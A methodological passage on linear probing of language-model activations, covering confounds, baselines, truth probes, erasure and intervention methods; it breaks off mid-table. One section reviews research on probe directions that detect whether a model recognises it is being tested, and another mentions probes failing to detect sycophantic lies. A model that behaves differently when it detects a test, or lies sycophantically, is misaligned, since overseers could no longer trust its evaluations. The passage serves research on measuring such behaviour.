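4. A linear classifier reads the activity much as other neurons would, so the brain can use whatever the classifier can read.

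Ritchie and colleagues dispute the fourth claim. They grant that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, but object that they are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one fMRI study, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion, even though most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half in V1 do. The likely explanation is that V1 has a bias in how it responds to different directions and V5/MT+ does not. Low scores can mislead too. In monkeys, researchers could not decode face identity from fMRI scans of an area where single-cell recordings show that it is strongly represented.

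Part of this criticism depends on the limits of brain scans. A voxel mixes the signals of many neurons, so a classifier can exploit irregularities in the mixture that no neuron receives. With a language model, the researcher has the complete activation, and the next block computes weighted sums of it. The fourth claim is therefore more plausible for language models than for brains. But training an SVM on activations still rewards any direction that separates the classes.

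*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding can work whenever there is a systematic mapping between two schemes, so successful decoding does not show which scheme the system uses.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

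- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

Harding tests the first criterion, Information, by training a probe, so it amounts to decodability. Storage is a stronger condition than Information but weaker than Use, which can be tested only by intervening on the activations. Harding also argues that a probe's success on unseen items shows that the correlation is systematic rather than coincidental. Such success does rule out coincidence, but a confound could still explain it, because the test items come from the same source as the training items, so naturalness predicts edibility in both.

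The third criterion concerns errors. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose a probe for edibility labels a pebble as edible. The layer has misrepresented the pebble if it stores edibility, but if it stores naturalness, it has represented the pebble correctly and the researcher has misnamed the probe. If nearly all of its errors are natural inedible objects and artificial edible ones, the probe is probably reading naturalness.

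*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this criterion out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes. Harding presents the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

### How a layer without edibility scores 80%

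The inference from a probe's score to storage has three premises:

1. The probe predicts the label on new items better than chance.
2. It does so from the activations, without leakage or memorised items.
3. No other variable carried by the activations predicts the label in these data.

If all three conditions hold, the activations must change with the variable itself. Researchers can test the first two with permutation tests, grouped folds and control tasks. The third is weak because it covers every possible variable, including unmeasured ones, and it is almost never strictly true of natural data.

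Suppose that a layer stores only whether an object is natural, and the list contains 300 objects:

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Edible | 120 | 30 |
| Inedible | 30 | 120 |

A probe for "edible" will learn to classify natural objects as edible and artificial ones as inedible. It classifies 240 of the 300 objects correctly (80%), and cross-validation will show similar accuracy on new objects from the same source. This accuracy would be highly significant in a permutation test.

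If the researcher scores natural and artificial objects separately, the probe's balanced accuracy falls to 50% in each group. Among the natural objects, for example, it labels everything edible, so it gets all the edible ones right and all the inedible ones wrong. Plain accuracy would not show this, because it is still 80% in each group.

Several weak confounds together can produce a higher score than any one of them alone. If a layer carries three properties that each agree with edibility for 80% of the objects, independently within each class, a probe that follows the majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time. A probe can therefore score higher than the best single confound even if the layer does not store edibility.

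### What the tests show for three layers

The next table shows the results of the main tests on three imaginary layers. The first stores only naturalness and the second only edibility, each as an entry of +1 or −1. The third stores both, naturalness as +1 or −1 and edibility as +0.5 or −0.5. The probe is the difference of means, trained on the list above except where noted.

| Test | Only naturalness | Only edibility | Both |
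|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original list | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a classifier given only naturalness | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy among objects with the same naturalness | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| AUC among objects with the same naturalness | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy after retraining on a balanced list | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after retraining with naturalness regressed out | 50% | 100% | 100% |
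| Accuracy on a new list without the correlation | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy on a new list with the correlation reversed | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Five of the eight tests do not distinguish the third layer from the first, although the third stores edibility perfectly. The class means of the third layer differ by 1.2 in the naturalness entry and by 1 in the edibility entry, so the probe's weights are proportional to 0.6 and 0.5. An edible natural object scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and an inedible natural object scores 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the probe classifies both as edible. But it ranks them in the right order, which is why the AUC is 1.

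Strata are groups of items with the same value of a confound. The AUC within strata is the better measure for this test, because a probe trained on confounded data may have its threshold in the wrong place for every stratum. The main drawback is lower precision. With 120 positive and 30 negative items, the AUC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of 0.059, or 0.042 when averaged over two such strata. A continuous confound such as length also has to be divided into bands, and still varies a little within each one. Bogdan's data would allow this test without new labels, since all 20 properties describe the same 300 objects.

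In a balanced or crossed design, the researcher chooses items so that every combination of target and confound is equally common. Naturalness then no longer predicts edibility, so using it would not improve the probe's accuracy. Balancing the original list would leave only 30 objects in each cell, or 120 in total. Collecting more objects solves this problem but can introduce new confounds. Edible artificial objects are mostly prepared foods such as bread and biscuits, so a probe might learn properties of baked goods.

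### Regressing out a confound

Regression removes a measured confound from the activations without discarding any items. For each entry h_j of the activation, the researcher fits a line h_j = a_j + b_j·c to the training items, where c is the confound, and subtracts the fitted values from both the training and test activations. The researcher then trains the probe on the residuals.

Di Cicco used this method on the probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B's code will pass its tests. Longer prompts might describe harder tasks, so the probe could be reading prompt length. In each random split, Di Cicco regressed each of the 2,560 entries on the number of tokens.

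| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 |
| Activations with prompt length regressed out | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Regressing out length removes only its linear effect. Suppose the model tends to solve prompts of medium length but not very short or very long ones, and one entry of the activation contains the squared distance from the average length. If lengths are symmetric around the average, this entry has no linear correlation with length. The regression would leave it unchanged, and a probe could still use it to predict the label from length alone.

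Di Cicco's baselines make this explanation unlikely. A random forest, a gradient boosting model and a small neural network, all of which can learn nonlinear relationships, had AUCs of 0.642 to 0.657 when given only the length. Length alone therefore seems unable to produce an AUC of 0.842, however the layer encodes it.

Task difficulty is a more serious alternative. The tasks come in three tiers, easy, medium and hard, and the model's first attempt passes on 40% of them. A probe could probably predict success well from a layer that stores only how hard a task looks and nothing about the program the model is about to write. Di Cicco did not adjust for difficulty. Computing the AUC within each tier would be a simple test.

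Regression can also weaken a real signal. In the layer that stores only edibility, the entry is +1 or −1 and its correlation with naturalness is 0.6. Regression subtracts 0.6 from natural objects and adds 0.6 to artificial ones, which leaves 0.4 for an apple and −0.4 for a chair. The gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 0.8. The probe still separates the classes perfectly here, but with realistic noise the smaller gap would lower its score, even though the layer has no information about naturalness beyond what edibility implies.

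Regressing out a confound can also cause the opposite error, adding information about the confound to data that had none. Suppose that a layer stores only naturalness and the researcher regresses out being found in a kitchen, k, coded as +1 or −1. On this list, half of the objects are natural, half belong in kitchens, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.6. The correction subtracts 0.6k, so an apple and a pebble, which both had a value of 1, end up at 0.4 and 1.6. The corrected data now differ by kitchen membership, and a probe for a related label could score higher because of it. One safeguard is to also score the corrected probe separately on kitchen and non-kitchen objects.

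### Baselines from the text

A classifier trained only on the confounds measures how much of a probe's score they could explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of such a classifier the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve with the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom. A probe's result is then the share of the headroom that it recovers:

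share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe for "edible" is 88% accurate, naturalness alone gives 80% and the ceiling is 100%, the share is 8/20, or 40%.

Garg used simple descriptions of the input, such as counts of short letter strings, to compute floors for several well-known probes. The scores are R² for locations and accuracy for the rest.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
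|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | 0.61 | about 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 for two models |
| Othello board: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Age, gender, education or status of a user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

In the board game Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs. The baseline uses only who placed each disc and ignores flips. A linear probe for the disc's colour does worse than this baseline, but a linear probe for whether the disc belongs to the player about to move does far better. The second result is good evidence that the layer takes flips into account.

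A layer can store a variable even if the probe scores at or below the floor, as in the earlier example, where the layer stores both properties. The conversations behind the last row were written to reveal the user's attributes, so a classifier trained on the words was bound to do well. Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents those attributes. A score above the floor shows only that the probe did better than the simple inputs the researcher thought to include.

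*Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much a layer adds to a baseline. Garg shows that this gain also needs a point of comparison. In a controlled experiment, small transformers estimated an effect from the results of several simulated studies. When the studies became noisier, the data contained less information about the effect, so the headroom (the largest possible gain over the baseline) fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the share of the headroom recovered stayed at 0.95, so the models had not become worse at extracting the information.

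### A case in which every correlate is known

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on artificial sentences with known hidden variables. To generate each sentence, a program picks one of 32 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for five rounds, which produces 32 tokens. At each level, every symbol has eight possible pairs, and no two symbols share a pair. Each sentence therefore has a tree of 63 variables, with 32 tokens and 31 hidden parents.

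A probe can partly recover a parent in this tree from any layer that encodes its children. There are 256 permitted pairs at each level, so each symbol is the left half of eight pairs on average. If all pairs are equally common, a probe that reads only the left child can predict the parent correctly at least 12.5% of the time, against 3.1% by chance. A probe for parents would therefore score well above chance even on a layer that encodes only the tokens.

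Cagnetta and Acevedo dealt with this by predicting in the other direction, using least squares to predict the activation from all 63 variables at once. A parent gets its own contribution only if the activation changes with it in a way that the other variables' separate contributions do not explain. At the embedding layer, each position encoded only its own token. After the first layer, the second position encoded the parent of the first two tokens instead.

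This is close to a direct test of the definition of storage, but the two children together determine their parent, so no experiment can hold both children fixed and vary the parent. The regression can only detect whether the layer represents the eight pairs of one parent more similarly than a sum of separate codes for the two children could. On real text, there is also no complete list of variables to control for.

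### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in the target and as little else as possible, such as "an edible mushroom" and "a poisonous mushroom". The researcher checks whether the probe scores the first text higher than the second. Because both texts are about a mushroom, the comparison holds fixed many correlates the researcher never thought of, such as size and origin.

The words that differ are also a confound, since a probe might respond to "poisonous" because it is an unpleasant word. Using the same words in both classes avoids this. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" are false. Each name occurs in one true and one false statement, so truth depends on the combination of names, as in an exclusive-or. If a layer only encoded each name separately, a linear probe on it would be right half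 the time.

A layer could still pass this test by storing whether the city and country match rather than whether the statement is true. Negated statements distinguish the two, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though the city and country match.

### Truth probes and negation

Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction, because probes trained on one set of statements worked on others. Levinstein and Herrmann were more sceptical. They found that earlier, nonlinear probes failed to generalise to negated statements.

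In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested this in four models, with most of their analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained logistic regression probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without negation. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, which means they gave nearly every false statement a higher truth score than the true ones.

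A probe for matching pairs would produce such a reversal, because matching and truth agree in every statement without a negation and disagree in every negated one. This resembles the list with the reversed correlation, except that the correlation here is perfect, so the score falls to zero rather than 20%.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of two directions, one that reverses its meaning under negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% and the second for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the second was dominant by the middle layers, where the probe trained on plain statements worked well on negated ones. The early layers may therefore store truth weakly in addition to matching, but training a probe only on plain statements does not push it to separate the two.

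*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe. It trained probes on statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes such as negation and weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks. Both explanations can be true, because an early layer of a capable model can still be confounded.

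### Transfer between kinds of truth

Garg's floors, the accuracies of a classifier that saw only strings of letters and words, make transfer results easier to interpret. Two of the data sets Marks and Tegmark used contain statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The classifier labelled these with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's high score on them shows little. But when Garg trained the classifier on both number data sets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%, which is chance level. The published probes reached 97% on the same transfer.

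In a second transfer test, probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities scored 96% to 99% on negated statements about translations, where the text classifier scored 50%. Neither wording nor matching can easily explain this result. However, nearly all the true statements in these data are widely accepted, so the probes could get the same scores if the layer stored only whether a statement is consistent with most texts.

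Common misconceptions can help separate truth from general acceptance because they are widely accepted but false. The benchmark TruthfulQA pairs them with correct answers. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that its probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. Adding other data sets to the training raised the AUC by 23 to 42 percentage points for three instruction-tuned models on two of these sets. These results are consistent with the idea that probes often learn acceptance when the training data do not separate it from truth, but differences in format between the data sets could explain the poor transfer equally well.

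*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, and lies told where the usual expectation of honesty is inverted. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every data set, so there is a direction that works across them, but training on one type does not find it.

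The same ambiguity affects *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which reports on probes trained to detect a model's correct answers on a range of tasks. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and only aligned probes transferred. The paper concludes that different domains use orthogonal subspaces. But a cosine of 0.4 is far above that of two random directions, and even when the probe directions for two tasks are very different, a third direction can work for both.

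If a probe fails to transfer to data with the correlation reversed, the layer may still contain a general signal, as was true for Bogdan's held-out herbivores and carnivores. A successful transfer is more informative because it rules out every confound that is absent or reversed in the new data, including those nobody has listed. It does not rule out confounds that hold in both data sets.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

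The wording of the prompt can be a confound even if the researcher never varies it. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions the two sets of probes found were almost orthogonal in early and middle layers. Directions from differently worded questions were much more similar. The truth directions in these layers therefore depend on whether the prompt asks the model to assess the statement.

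The problem is worse when the prompt defines the classes. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually compute these as the difference between mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use. If each class has only one wording, the wording predicts the class perfectly, and no analysis of these data can separate the effect of the wording from that of the class.

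Noël therefore wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings and paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing, which gave 36 pairs. Every framing surrounded the same task texts, so the tasks could not contribute to the difference. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings, while 40% was specific to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing.

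The high agreement between halves shows that more tasks would not change the direction. Even a direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. But a direction that reflects a confound would also be stable, so the agreement would give false reassurance to a researcher who had used only one pair.

The choice of framing could also reverse a conclusion about how the score changes with model size. Noël scored the directions on 400 separate texts in four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. When one test framing was paired with each of three ordinary-use framings, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within this range.

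The texts used for scoring were also confounded, because the examples of testing were multiple-choice questions and the examples of ordinary use were real requests from users. A classifier based only on which words occurred in each text separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "write". Noël also built meaningless directions by randomly swapping the two sides of each contrast in the data released with one of the published studies. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

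The remedy for naturalness and edibility also applies to claims that a model stores a variable. The researcher writes several wordings for each class, trains the probe on some and tests it on the others, keeping the tasks identical in both classes. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine pairs of framings under favourable assumptions, whereas current studies typically use one.

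## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a layer stores the variable itself, the model may not use it. Later blocks read the residual stream through their own weights, so their output may not depend on a direction along which the activations clearly differ. Testing whether the model uses the variable therefore requires intervening on the activations.

### Properties the task does not need

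Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a grammatical property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For the tense experiment, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Because tense never varied, it could not help the model choose an answer. They trained comparison models on the same number of pairs from the full data, where tense varies.

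Ravichander and colleagues then trained a small neural network as a probe to tell past from present tense. For one type of recurrent model, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the model that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the comparison model. Chance was 50%. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

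In a second experiment, the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. This is close to a pure case of a model storing information it does not use, because a letter inserted at random correlates with hardly anything else. Training penalises a model for wrong answers, but usually not for keeping information that the answers do not require. The probe was less accurate when the model's vectors had fewer entries.

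### Deleting a variable

The simplest intervention projects out the probe direction. Let ŵ be the weight vector divided by its length. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h at one layer with

h′ = h − (ŵ·h) ŵ

and lets the later layers continue from h′. The original probe now gives every item the same score, b.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, repeats this step. The researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on the result, and continues until no linear probe does better than always predicting the larger class. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to the vectors of words associated with men or women, the accuracy of a linear SVM fell from 100% to 49.3%.

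*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, including hinge loss. To erase a variable from every linear probe, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. For two classes, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · (δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

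where μ is the mean of all activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and δ is the difference between the class means. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, Σ⁻¹δ is a filter and δ is the pattern. The formula measures the variable with the filter and subtracts the corresponding amount of the pattern. Of all linear maps (with a constant) that equalise the means, this one changes the activations least.

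*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) also uses a single step, projecting out δ itself. On word vectors, this protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

The earlier four-item example, with positive items (1, 0) and (1, 4) and negative items (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), shows how the methods differ. The last column gives the average squared distance the items move.

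| Method | Positive items afterwards | Negative items afterwards | Best AUC of a new linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the SVM direction | (0, 0), (0, 4) | (0, 0), (0, −4) | 0.875 | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0.5 | 9 |
| Project out the difference of means | (0.8, −0.4), (−0.8, 0.4) | (−0.8, 0.4), (0.8, −0.4) | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| LEACE | (0, −2), (0, 2) | (0, 2), (0, −2) | 0.5 | 5 |

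Projecting out the SVM direction leaves most of the difference between the classes in the second entry. INLP removes that remaining difference, but only by deleting everything else in the activations.

The eraser is guaranteed to equalize the class means only on the items used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that some difference remains on new data, with a squared size that grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items used to fit the eraser. For a layer with 3,072 dimensions, 300 objects are therefore far too few. If a new probe is cross-validated on the same items used to fit the eraser, it tends to score below chance. This is because the class means are equal over all the items, so any difference in the training folds implies an opposite difference in the test fold. The researcher should fit the eraser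 on one set of items and use others to train and test the new probe.

### Changing its value

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The difference of means is usually a better choice for v than the probe's weights, because the weights also cancel noise. Adding a vector changes the activation's length as well as its direction, which can degrade the model's text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length.

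The researchers built a separate target for each question. They took the mean of the activations that had led to the correct answer when inserted into the prompt for a direct answer, and subtracted half the mean of those that had not. Rotating the prompt's last activation to this target raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%. However, sorting the activations required knowing the correct answer, so the target may partly contain the answer. Averaging the targets over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, although linear probes separated the two kinds of activation well.

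Successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary text, especially if α moves the activation further than any real text would.

Swapping activations between inputs keeps the new value within the normal range. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an activation. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the corresponding one. If the model answers "Paris", the activation was enough to change the answer. To test a single direction v of length 1, the researcher transfers only the component along it from input A to input B:

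h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Swapping a whole activation and deleting one direction can give opposite impressions of the same layer. *Refit the Probe* tested the model Mamba-130M on parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd. Swapping in the activation from another input at the second-to-last layer moved the output 97.5% of the way to the output for that input. But deleting the probe direction did not reduce accuracy clearly more than deleting a random direction at any layer.

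### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, were the first to combine INLP with a test of the model's behaviour. They studied BERT, a transformer trained to predict words from their context. They removed a grammatical property from its last layer, where the activations have 768 entries, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In this experiment the word was visible in the input, and the intact model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

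| Property removed | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
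| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes read phrase boundaries far better than the majority baseline, but removing the boundary information did not lower word accuracy. Removing the information about the 12 parts of speech lowered word accuracy by 32 points, compared with four points for removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the relations.

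Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They gave the true labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but to only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other information as well.

They found almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it. But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this test could not have detected a moderate relationship. The two phrase-boundary results are stronger evidence that a property can be decodable without the model using it.

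Whether the model uses a property also depends on the layer and the behaviour tested. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect of removing phrase-end information was largest at layer 6. The model may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer need them in its last layers.

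### The premises of an ablation

The argument from an ablation to use has three premises:

1. The intervention removed the variable from the layer.
2. It damaged nothing else that the model needs for the task.
3. The model's behaviour changed.

If all three premises are true, the model used the variable. The third is easy to check once the researcher has chosen a behaviour to measure, such as the probability of "eat" after "An apple is something you can" for edibility in Llama-3.2-3b. If the behaviour stays the same, concluding that the model does not use the variable also depends on the first premise.

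*Refit the Probe* tests that premise by training a new probe on the activations after the ablation. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. In a small Mamba model, which updates a running state instead of using attention, the original probe read parity with an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one with 0.988. Removing every direction used by a multiclass probe did not erase the variable either.

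Suppose a layer contains a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Ablating the direction the probe reads leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second entry. If the next block reads the first entry, the model fails at its task, but if the block reads the second, the model's output doesn't change. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

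The example assumes a probe that gives no weight to one of the copies. An SVM would weight two exact copies equally, so projecting out its direction would delete both. But copies in real activations have different amounts of noise, and the SVM gives little weight to the noisier ones, such as the second entry in the four-item example.

### What happens after a fuller erasure

*Refit the Probe* then used INLP to remove many directions instead of one. The paper measures loss as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears, so a loss of 1 means the model does no better than guessing. On parity and on a task that tracks permutations, removing one direction had caused a loss of at most 0.05 in the small models. Removing up to 100 directions with INLP caused a loss between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine out of ten combinations of model and task. Removing random subspaces of the same size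 caused a loss of at most 0.04.

Two larger pretrained models, fine-tuned on parity, gave similar results. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces of equal size. The erasure was often incomplete. After INLP had removed up to 256 of the 768 directions, new probes were still 54% and 64% accurate on average. Across parity and brackets, the erasure reduced probes to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. The losses show that the models needed something in the deleted directions, but with incomplete erasure, a loss of zero would have been weak evidence that the models didn't use the variable.

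After INLP removed 23 directions in one run of the small Mamba model, a new probe performed at chance, but the model still solved parity as well as before. The model presumably relied on information that a linear probe could not read.

The layer where the probe is most accurate can differ from the layer where ablation does the most damage. For brackets, the probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, the last one, where removing the probe's direction caused a loss of 0.19. The largest loss, 0.30, was at layer 7. On Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where the loss was below 0.01, while the largest loss was 0.46 at layer 19. Each loss is an average over four runs, and Pythia's loss at layer 7 varied so much between runs that the difference from layer 11 is uncertain.

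On brackets, the two peaks differ in every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* studied. On parity and permutations, both peaks were at layer 11 for Pythia-160M, so the paper's conclusion that the peaks differ in every pretrained model is true only for brackets. These losses also come from removing single directions, so they measure how much the model depends on one way of reading the variable rather than on the variable itself.

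### Damage from the intervention itself

Removing random subspaces tests the second premise, because deleting enough dimensions will damage a model whatever they contain. In the small transformer trained on brackets, removing 100 of the 128 dimensions with INLP reduced performance by 0.93, compared with 0.59 for 100 random dimensions. Removing only 32 directions gives a clearer result, with drops of 0.83 for INLP and 0.04 for random directions.

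This control is weak, because activations usually vary less along a random direction than along a probe direction. *Refit the Probe* therefore also removed single random directions with about the same variance as the probe direction. None of these controls caused a loss of more than 0.004, so removing variance does not by itself explain the losses from removing the probe directions.

Swapping activations can fail the second premise in a different way, by changing the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. Now let x be 1 and swap in the component of an input of 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

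(1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5

The swap works perfectly, even though v doesn't carry the input to the output when the network runs normally. In a normal run, the signal passes through the third unit and the second is always 0. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and uses it to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

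They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a text introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gave something to, the model correctly continues with "Mary". They looked for a direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward block that represents which name comes first. Swapping the values along this direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average. Swapping all of the block's hidden units increased the preference by 8%. Swapping along only the part of the direction that can affect the block's output reduced it by 14%.

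A direction in the residual stream, by contrast, reduced the preference by 141%, and by 128% after the same correction. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the idea that such directions are illusions. They applied the correction to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true route. With the correction, swapping an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction the network clearly uses would fail the test. They also note that the swap in GPT-2's feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find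 any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters because several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer.

The reply shows that the correction is an unreliable test but does not affect the result of swapping the whole block. Both papers accept that the small network can also be described as adding two copies of the input that cancel out. Under that description, v carries a signal, but the first two units together still contribute nothing to the output. Swapping all of a block's units measures the block's net contribution, and this GPT-2 block did not help pass on the order of the names. A researcher who finds an effect along one direction should therefore also swap the whole block.

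### Nonlinear copies and correlates

INLP and LEACE protect only against linear probes. After INLP reduced the SVM's accuracy on the word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network could still tell the two groups of words apart with 85.0% accuracy. A feed-forward block is also nonlinear, so it could use the information that remains.

Later layers can also restore a variable that was erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 points. So if a model behaves the same after a variable is erased at a single layer, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the variable. *LEACE* applies its formula at every layer in turn to make recovery harder.

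A change in behaviour can also mislead, because erasing a variable affects its correlates. In the earlier list of 300 objects, 80% of the natural objects were edible and 80% of the artificial ones were not. Suppose that a layer stores only naturalness, as an entry of +1 or −1. The entry's mean differs between edible and inedible objects, so applying LEACE to the label "edible" deletes the entry completely. If the model uses naturalness, its output may change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it uses edibility. Deleting random subspaces for comparison would not reveal the mistake, because the model does use the direction that LEACE deleted.

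If the layer stores edibility as well, as a second entry of +0.5 or −0.5, LEACE leaves a mixture. The second entry becomes zero for every object, and the first takes these values:

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
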